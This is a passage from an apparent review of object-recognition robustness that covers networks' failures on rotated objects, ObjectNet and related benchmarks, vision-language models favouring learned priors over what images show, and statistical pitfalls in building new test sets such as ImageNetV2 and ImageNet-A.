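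The 3% figure reflects distance as well as rotation, so it isn't the share of rotations the network could recognise. Many random poses put the object far from the camera, and the network's correct answers were concentrated among nearby objects. Rotation clearly mattered too, because the network did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

Small changes could also cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that the network had recognised and varied one setting at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees, a sideways shift of 2 pixels or a 5.4% change in size was typically enough to produce a wrong answer. However, these starting poses came from the random ones, few of which the network recognised, so many were probably borderline. The network may tolerate larger changes to an ordinary view, such as a bus seen from the side.

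Training on odd poses helped only with the objects used in training. After AlexNet trained on difficult poses of the 30 models, its error rate on random poses of those models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other models of the same kinds of object, it was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what one particular bus looks like from underneath, which didn't help it much in recognizing other buses. Thirty models is a very small training set, so this experiment doesn't rule out that training on thousands would work.

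Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of rotation by keeping each object near the centre and at a fixed distance. They rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time and tested 38 networks. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than for upright objects, with an average drop of 29.5 points. Rotation in depth reduced accuracy most at 90 degrees. A large version of Noisy Student had the smallest drop, but it still misclassified a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp.

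Noisy Student's training included images rotated in the image plane. It recognized objects very well when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole image this way. It did less well when they rotated only the object, either in depth or in the image plane against an upright background. Training on in-plane rotations may still have helped somewhat with recognizing objects rotated in depth. Another network, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion images without rotated ones and did no better than Noisy Student, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

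Accuracy also falls further when difficulties are combined. If a network recognises 80% of objects when they are turned and 70% when they are small, and the two kinds of failure are independent, it should recognise 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of objects that are both turned and small. Abbas and Deny found that multiplying accuracies in this way predicted most networks' combined accuracy well. When objects were turned about all three axes and also shrunk, even Noisy Student's accuracy fell to about 75%.

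The losses were much smaller on real footage. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. The networks scored an average of 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large collections lost almost nothing. However, walking around an object does not produce upside-down views of it, so the frames did not test those.

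### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in odd positions at home. Each photographer picked an available object from a short list and was told where to put it (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), which of 50 ways to turn it, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. To explain the rotation, the phone showed a moving box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. The photographer lined up the object with the box on the camera screen, usually to within about 20 degrees. The instructions included no example pictures of the object, because these might have led people to choose objects that looked like the pictures.

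Nearly 6,000 people sent in 95,824 photographs. Barbu and colleagues rejected about half, many of them pictures of a screen taken by people who didn't have the object. The 50,000 they kept cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these 113, leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people scored around 95% when asked which objects were present.

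It is less clear how much of the drop came from each of the three instructions. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. But they ranked the rooms separately for each category, and a category has only about 40 photographs per room. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard error for 40 photographs is about 7 points, so even if all four rooms were equally hard, the best would beat the worst by about two standard errors, or more than 10 points, by chance. The problem is worse for rotations, because each category has only about three photographs per rotation.

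### Cropping to the object

Accuracy on ObjectNet also dropped for a simpler reason, which is that a photograph can show several objects but only one label counts as correct. If a photograph of a banana in a kitchen also shows a toaster, a network that answers "toaster" is marked wrong, although it may have recognised a real object. Barbu and colleagues describe many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, disagrees, and points out that networks trained on ImageNet had learned mostly from pictures of a single object.

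To measure the effect, Borji drew boxes around the named objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than Borji measured on the full photographs, and 10 to 15 points higher than the better full-photograph scores that Barbu and colleagues had published. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

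Cropping removes competing objects and makes the named object larger in the network's input, but it doesn't turn the object the right way up. Borji found that a large gap in accuracy between ObjectNet and ImageNet remained after cropping, so clutter was only part of the problem. In a real kitchen, nobody draws a box around the object for the camera, so the score on full photographs is more realistic unless another program finds the object first.

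Cropping too tightly can also reduce accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports a test on ImageNet photographs cropped closely around each labelled object. When the researchers widened each crop as far as they could without including another labelled object, accuracy rose by about 10 points. Some of this gain may come from an easier set of objects, because the wider-crop test excluded objects that overlapped others, which are probably harder to recognise. The rest suggests that networks benefit from seeing some of an object's surroundings. This helps in familiar scenes such as a typical kitchen, but relying on surroundings can cause errors when the object is somewhere unusual.

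Models have since closed most of the gap on ObjectNet. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception Encoder* that their largest model scored 88.2% on the 113 shared categories and 79.0% on all 313. It learned from images, videos and captions in the same way as CLIP. SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google, scored 88.0% and 78.1%. The Perception Encoder model's 88.2% is higher than its 85.4% on ImageNet, but choosing the right category is harder on ImageNet, which has far more categories, many of them hard to tell apart. The 95% for people isn't quite comparable with the models' scores either, because people named everything in the scene, which gave them more chances to include the right object than a single answer does.

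### People and models on the same rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and AI models on the same pictures. They took 3D models of 51 objects that have a clear upright position, such as a guitar, a cannon and a frying pan, and rendered each one in 180 random rotations with no background. For each object, the test used one upright picture, one rotated picture that the Noisy Student model recognised and one that it got wrong. Noisy Student made no mistakes on six objects, so the test had 147 pictures.

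Observers chose between two names for each picture, the correct one and a plausible wrong one, usually taken from Noisy Student's predictions. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, and then the two names appeared. Afterwards they saw the same pictures with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score 50.

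| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

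An observer who recognises a fraction k of the pictures and guesses between two names for the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2 on average. A score of 67.1% then means recognising about 34% of the rotated objects, and 98.9% means about 98%. This conversion is rough because the wrong names were meant to be tempting, and an observer who is misled does worse than one who guesses.

When Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only 10 degrees, the five networks scored between 91% and 100%, so the artificial look of the pictures did not cause their errors at unusual angles. The plain background also kept both people and networks from using the surroundings as a clue. That makes the effect of rotation easy to isolate, but the results don't show how well the same people and networks would recognize an overturned chair in a real room.

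Using Noisy Student to choose the pictures exaggerated the gap between people and networks. Networks tend to fail on the same images, and the five averaged only 54.2% on the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had got wrong. They averaged 80.0% on the ones it had got right. Although that selection favoured the networks, people with no time limit were nearly 100% accurate on those pictures too, so people's advantage over these five networks is real, but smaller than the overall averages suggest. On LAION-C, the best models matched or beat the best people, but its distortions leave objects in their usual poses.

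The vision-language models varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost as accurate as people, while Claude 3 Opus's score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that reading the two names may have helped these models reinterpret the pictures, which the five vision networks could not do. Gemini may also have learned from more pictures of rotated objects, or from these same objects, since the 3D models were available online. Small differences between the models mean little, because there were only 96 rotated pictures and rewording the question lowered Gemini's score on the harder ones from 95% to 91%.

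### What people may be doing with the extra time

People recognized upright objects about as well when given 150 milliseconds as with no time limit, but the time limit made rotated objects harder to recognize. In 1985 the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur found that the further a drawing of an everyday object was turned from upright, the longer people took to name it. A standard vision network, by contrast, does the same amount of computation for every picture.

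One possible reason people need longer is that the brain is still gathering evidence. Signals in the visual system are noisy, and averaging more of them reduces the noise. If the noise in each sample is independent, averaging four times as many samples halves the noise in the average. Coarse and fine details also reach the visual areas of the brain at different times, so a very short display may cut off some of the detail a person needs to recognise an odd view.

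Feedback within the visual system is another possible explanation. According to earlier work that Ollikka and colleagues review, it begins only after about 80 milliseconds and may help group features into objects and fill in hidden parts. The flickering noise probably interrupts this feedback, like the mask in the Tübingen experiments. Exchanges with brain areas outside the visual system seem to start only after about 150 milliseconds, so they are unlikely to explain why people did so much better at 150 milliseconds than at 40, but they and eye movements could contribute to the later improvement.

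The experiment can't separate the effects of evidence gathering and feedback, and the brain may use feedback to gather evidence. The improvement between 150 milliseconds and no time limit is also harder to interpret than the one between 40 and 150 milliseconds. With no time limit, people saw the two names next to the picture, so they could look for features such as a guitar's neck or a cannon's wheels. They had also seen each picture once before, although Ollikka and colleagues expect that this made little difference.

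People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the five networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. Most people failed to recognise a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade, but all the networks identified it correctly. Ollikka and colleagues think people relied more on overall structure and networks more on detail, but they base this on looking through examples and did not vary structure and detail separately.

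### Keeping track of a scene from several angles

Later models have replaced all the vision-language models in that experiment. Some newer tests measure whether a model can tell what has stayed the same when the camera moves. In MOCHI, an earlier test, an observer sees two views of one object and one view of another, and has to pick out the different object.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, did something similar with whole rooms. Each of their 1,000 questions has four computer-drawn pictures of a room from different angles. Three show the same room, and in the fourth something has changed, such as a basketball missing from a spot that is in plain view. The model has to find the picture that contradicts the others, without mistaking an object that is hidden or out of frame for one that is gone.

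Ten people averaged 83.3% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%. The other five models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all scored below 25%, which is what random guessing would give. The results, in per cent, depended heavily on the type of change:

| What changed | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped places | 97.0 | 92.1 |
| An object's identity or appearance | 97.0 | 83.2 |
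| The room became its mirror image | 95.0 | 64.4 |
| An object disappeared | 98.0 | 61.4 |
| An object moved | 71.6 | 27.2 |
| An object rotated | 76.0 | 7.2 |

GPT-6 Astra Pro is evidently good at working out which object is which from different angles, but very poor at judging whether an object has turned. Its score of 7.2% is far below chance because many questions include an unchanged view that looks as if it has changed. Cao and colleagues designed these misleading views after studying which pictures fooled earlier models, so the test probably overstates the gap between models and people. When they replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one in a set of trial questions, GPT-6 Astra Pro found every swapped or missing object, but its score on moved objects rose only from below 30% to above 60%.

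With instructions explaining how to compare the views, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 40% on 100 selected questions. Adding the exact camera positions raised its score to 61% overall, and from 20% to 70% for moved objects. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out how the camera has moved, although rotated objects remained hard, with a score of 39%.

A model with this weakness can still name every object in the room correctly. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports scores of 92.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 71.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a broader set of 24 kinds of visual puzzle, some involving folding or three-dimensional views. The scores fell to 80.6%, 73.0% and 48.7%, respectively, on out-of-distribution versions of the puzzles.

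Training can reduce this weakness. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 700 of their questions, with explanations of what had changed and which views showed it. On 201 questions about other rooms, its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 41.8%, and on rotated objects from 23.9% to 58.2%. They trained only the language part of the model, not the part that processes images, so at least some information about which way an object faced must already have been reaching the language part without being used.

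## When expectation overrides what the image shows

A vision-language model can name an animal correctly and still miscount its legs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, models often answer two.

To report how many legs a peacock has in an image, a model can recognise the peacock and recall that birds have two legs, or it can find the legs and count them. Both methods give the right answer for almost any real peacock, so training on ordinary photographs does little to favour counting. Recall is a shortcut, like using the grass in the background to identify a cow, except that it depends on recognising the animal correctly.

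### From image to answer

In a vision-language model, an image encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of the image. The model converts each list into a *token*, the form that its language model uses for words. The words of the question also become tokens, and the language model receives all the tokens in one sequence.

The language model then updates the tokens layer by layer. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which pass information between tokens. A head gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on the legs means less on everything else. Each layer also has a block that processes every token separately, and earlier research suggests that these blocks hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the final token into a probability for every possible next word.

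The picture and the model's knowledge both affect the probabilities the model gives to the next word. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion parameters) gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. In Gemma 3, a larger model, "moon" fell from 100% to 0.02%.

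### CounterCount

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part. The other shows the same scene with a different number, such as four ears on a rabbit or six wheels on a car. The researchers checked every pair by hand, then asked 16 models how many ears, wheels or other parts the subject had, with four numbers to choose from.

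The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per picture, which makes them higher than a typical person's score. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. But the votes show that the altered pictures have a clear answer.

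A high score on ordinary pictures did not guarantee careful counting. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The best score on the altered pictures was 64.6%, from Gemma-4-31B.

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual number. Random choices among the three wrong options would match the usual number about a third of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models favour what they have learned over what the picture shows, and that poor counting can't be the main problem because it would produce more varied errors.

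That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because poor counting could produce the same errors. A model that can't tell whether a dog has four legs or five should guess four, since four is far more common. Counting ability clearly mattered to some extent, as accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

The models missed absent parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. This would be a serious weakness in a system that inspects products for missing screws. The models were also more accurate on altered buildings (82%) than on altered insects (20%), perhaps because real buildings vary more than real insects do.

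### What reduced the errors

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the picture. The table shows the average gain on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 |
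| Increasing attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 |

Warning the models to "Count only what you actually see" raised their average to just 53.8%. The human score, already close to the maximum, hardly changed. Replacing a word like "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the models were evidently getting the usual number from recognising the subject in the picture. The gain from blurring fits this explanation, because blurring makes the subject harder to recognise, though a leg or a feather is often still enough to identify it.

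Alzahrani and colleagues doubled or tripled the weight that selected attention heads gave to the relevant patches. If the legs have 10% of a head's attention and their weight triples, their new share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90) = 25%. This adds no information to the model, so any improvement suggests that the model already had some evidence it wasn't using. But the researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model, so part of the 3.3-point gain may be luck. Both this method and the blurring also need a person to mark the parts in advance, so they are more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

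### When the picture distorts general knowledge

Models also make the opposite error. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made a set of pictures called Visual CounterFact, in which everyday objects have the wrong colour or relative size, such as a blue strawberry or a fly bigger than a strawberry. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, either what colour *this* strawberry is or what colour *most* strawberries are. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

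| Model | "This", recoloured picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The models were good at naming the colour shown, and many of their mistakes were close, such as gold for orange. But when shown a blue strawberry, they often answered that most strawberries are blue.

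The models relied on the image for colour but often on prior knowledge for the number of legs, plausibly because colour is easier to detect. The blue of a strawberry fills many image patches, while an extra leg fills only a few, and the model has to separate it from the other legs. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two experiments directly, and the experiments used different models.

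### The heads that recall the usual answer

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, investigated which parts of a model determine whether its answer follows the image or the expectation. They used the recoloured pictures and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They showed each model the same blue strawberry twice, asking once about its colour "here" and once about the colour of strawberries "usually", and recorded the output of every attention head both times. They then repeated one run, but replaced a single head's output with the one recorded under the other question. If the answer changed from red to blue, that head helped determine which colour the model gave.

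Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. The researchers then switched off all the heads that promoted the change, by setting their outputs to zero. With these heads off, 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the correct answers about the colour in the picture changed.

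Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default, and need a small group of heads to answer with what is usual instead. The evidence about the heads they found is strong, because they switched those heads off and observed the effect. But the difference between the two kinds of answer may be partly due to how they searched for heads. When they searched by changing the picture and keeping the question the same, switching off the heads they found changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the colour shown.

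The pattern also held for other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Switching off the heads changed 38% to 59% of answers about what is usual and 4% to 14% of answers about the picture, but these figures come from only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

It is less clear when stored knowledge and visual information each take effect. Golovanevsky and colleagues read off the answer a model would give if it stopped at each layer, and found that the object's usual colour tended to lead in earlier layers and the colour shown overtook it later. Lietzow and colleagues found that visual information could change the final answer from an earlier layer than stored knowledge could. The two methods measure different things, so both results may be right.

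This probably can't explain the three-legged peacock by itself. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, so they left out every case where knowledge wrongly overrode the picture. They also didn't test counting. The heads that retrieve "red" when somebody asks for the usual colour may also retrieve "two" when somebody asks for a count, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

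Researchers can already steer a model towards either what the image shows or what it expects. Golovanevsky and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity under the "this" and "most" questions. Adding this difference as the model ran changed 92.5% of its colour answers from the usual colour to the one shown, and changed 74.6% of its size answers in the same way. However, somebody has to decide first whether the model should follow the image or its expectation.

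### Giving examples in the prompt

A simpler method is to show the model some solved examples before the real question, without changing its weights. In October 2026 Wang and colleagues tested this with up to 32 examples, each with a picture, a question and the right answer, such as a dog with five legs and the answer "5". Where possible, the examples included every answer equally often and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones, so a model could not do better just by learning to favour one answer.

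The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model tested, in percentage points.

| Question | Altered or unusual pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +12.3 | +2.9 |
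| All questions | +27.2 | +2.9 |

These gains are much larger than the 4-point gain from a written warning on CounterCount, although the pictures and most of the models were different. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families also improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points on ordinary and unusual pictures combined. The gain on colour suggests that knowledge sometimes overrides even easily visible evidence.

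The examples raise the model's counting accuracy by 29.4 points on unusual pictures but lower it by 6.3 points on ordinary ones, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures are unusual. Far fewer than 18% of real animals have the wrong number of legs, so the model would count legs in ordinary wildlife photographs more accurately without the examples.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models could already extract the right answer from the pictures, and that the examples made them use it. They reason that accuracy would have risen similarly on both kinds of picture if the examples had only taught the answer format. This argument is fairly weak because accuracy on ordinary pictures was already close to the maximum and had little room to rise.

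The researchers got better evidence by hiding part of the image from the model. They used a technique that attaches approximate words to image tokens, then blocked the tokens labelled "peacock" and kept those labelled "leg". When the model was given no examples, this raised the counting accuracy of Gemma-4 31B from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other image tokens at random helped less. The model evidently could count the legs in many of the pictures it had got wrong, so poor counting can't explain all of its errors.

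It does explain some of them. The examples helped less when an altered animal had four or five legs. On plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, where there is no usual number to recall, the examples did not reliably help, and at some counts, including 10 and 15, the model was less accurate with them than without.

### BabyVision and the pace of change

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests visual skills with puzzles for which general knowledge is little help. Its 388 questions are based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a smaller pilot test, the model scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

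The questions belong to four groups, which differ in how much they have to do with recognising objects:

- *Fine discrimination* is the most relevant. It includes finding the odd one out and matching a figure to its shadow, which both depend on small differences in shape. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.4% on shadows and adults 100%.
- *Spatial perception* is relevant to recognising objects from unusual angles. In counting three-dimensional blocks, the best model reached only 20.5%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.
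- *Visual tracking* mostly means following a line through a tangle or a maze, which has little to do with recognition.
- *Pattern recognition* means working out the rule behind a set of shapes, which is closer to an intelligence test.

None of these tasks resembles ordinary object naming, so a score of 49.7% does not mean that a model would misidentify half the objects in a kitchen.

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly. Alibaba (2026) released Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and reported a score of 82.0% in its release notes, which Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces. The notes also list scores for models that could write and run code, for example to enlarge part of a picture or compare pixels exactly.

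| Observer | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 90.5 |

Code more than doubled the score of Claude Fable 5. As with long addition, an explicit procedure made up for much of the learned function's unreliability. Larger models only partly explain the improvement without code. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team lists 65.7% for a version with 27 billion parameters and 28.9% for the previous version of the same size. Some of the rise may come from training on similar puzzles, which would improve these scores more than vision in general. No BabyVision scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 had turned up by early December 2026.

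A model can outscore another on BabyVision but do worse when an image contradicts expectations. The August release notes also cover VLMsAreBiased, an earlier test that includes images of familiar animals with an added leg. Qwen3.8-Max again did best, with 88.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 10 points on BabyVision without code, but scored 59.8% on VLMsAreBiased, compared with Gemini's 74.1%.

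## Measuring accuracy on newly collected images

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing networks on the same ImageNet validation photographs. They kept the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes may have helped only on those photographs. Luck alone would inflate the best score. If 1,000 networks each had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the highest score on 50,000 photographs would be about 75.6%, and that network would score about 75% on new ones. Deliberate tuning could inflate a score by much more. Testing on newly collected photographs can reveal this inflation, even if they aren't chosen to be difficult.

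### ImageNetV2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the steps used to create ImageNet. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at 48 images at a time and picked the ones that showed a given category, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. For each category, Recht and colleagues chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, and removed any mistakes by hand. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

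Most networks lost between 11 and 14 percentage points. These are four of the results, in per cent:

| Network | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the originals | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

With 10,000 photographs, the margin of error is at most about 1 point, so chance can't explain the fall. Tuning to the old photographs is also an unlikely explanation, because the networks stayed in almost the same order. Their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

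new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the old photographs came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. The most recent networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than the older networks did. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated the old scores, though this experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every network's score by the same amount.

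Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they showed how easily the selection of images can cause this. From the same pool of Flickr images, they built a second set using only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and a third using the ten most-picked images in each category. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the second set than on the original images, and 2.1 points higher on the third. Although all the images had correct labels, the choice among them changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks, excluding AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy.

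### The reply about selection bias

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the extra difficulty to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of an image's selection frequency. The paper compares this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads every time and look like a trick coin, though it will probably land tails within a few more flips.

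The same thing can happen with photographs. Suppose that 90% of workers would pick a clear photograph and 60% would pick an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's photographs are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only 20% of those in the Flickr pool are. By Bayes' theorem, a photograph that eight out of ten workers picked has an 86% chance of being clear if it came from ImageNet, but only a 29% chance if it came from Flickr. Matching the two sets on the measured frequency therefore gives the new set a smaller share of clear photographs.

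Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. Workers picked the original photographs 85.2% of the time on average and the new ones 80.7%, although in the first measurement they had picked the new ones slightly more often. After correcting for this difference, the team estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained, with a margin of error of 1.5. The slope of the line fell to 1.01, so better networks no longer appeared to lose less accuracy, but there was still no sign of the diminishing returns that tuning would cause.

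The exact figure depends on a statistical model of the true selection frequencies, and a simpler correction left a drop of 4.6 points. The bias itself is well established. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching using five of the original workers' judgements per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

Their reply explains where the harder photographs came from, but networks still lose a lot of accuracy on them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the original and new photographs, so whatever makes the new ones harder seems to affect networks more than people.

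### ImageNet-A

Other researchers set out to collect difficult images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. The researchers downloaded photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a photograph if either version named it correctly from any of ten crops, or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, then picked clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 test, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand.

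A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of the images right, while ordinary networks get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same categories. The students who built the set estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%. Many of the errors seemed to come from shortcuts, such as labelling a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird". The network's labels for different frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

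ResNet-50's 98% failure rate applies to the photographs left after filtering, not to natural photographs in general. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures, mostly because the networks had some success with them.

Choosing images that one network misclassifies also makes comparisons with other networks unfair. Suppose two networks each misclassify 20% of photographs, and their errors are independent. On a test made only of the first network's errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 80%, though they are equally accurate. Real networks share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A changes sharply at ResNet-50's level of accuracy. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage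 point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-A is therefore good for finding weaknesses that many networks of its time shared, but it was likely to become easier for later networks. By early 2021, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet had reached 28.2% accuracy. The largest Perception Encoder model of 2025, which had nearly closed the gap on ObjectNet, scored 92.6%.

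### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of images showing renditions of objects, such as cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's workers had been told to choose photographs and leave out paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues found the renditions mainly by searching Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers and then graduate students checked the results, leaving 30,000 images in 200 categories. ResNet-50's accuracy was 92.1% on ordinary photographs of these categories and 36.1% on the renditions.

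Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 category names, keeping only black-and-white results. They removed irrelevant pictures by hand and kept 50 per category, adding flipped and rotated copies where there were too few. The dataset therefore holds somewhat less information than 50,000 separate sketches would, and some images test rotation as well as drawing style. AlexNet classified 12% of the images correctly.

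Both sets are useful for testing whether a network can recognise an object without its natural texture, and ImageNet-Sketch also removes colour. Neither is much use for testing recognition in fog or from unusual angles. Like ImageNet-C, they are a weaker test for models trained on web images, which include many cartoons and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues made this point about a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

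When a test changes several things at once, you can't tell which of them caused the errors. To avoid this, the group that built ImageNet-R also made a test from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts. They trained networks on North American shops photographed in 2019 with a new type of camera, then changed only the year, only the camera or only the country. Changing the year or the camera had little effect, but error rates roughly doubled on shops in France, where the buildings and shop designs look different.

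### How ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

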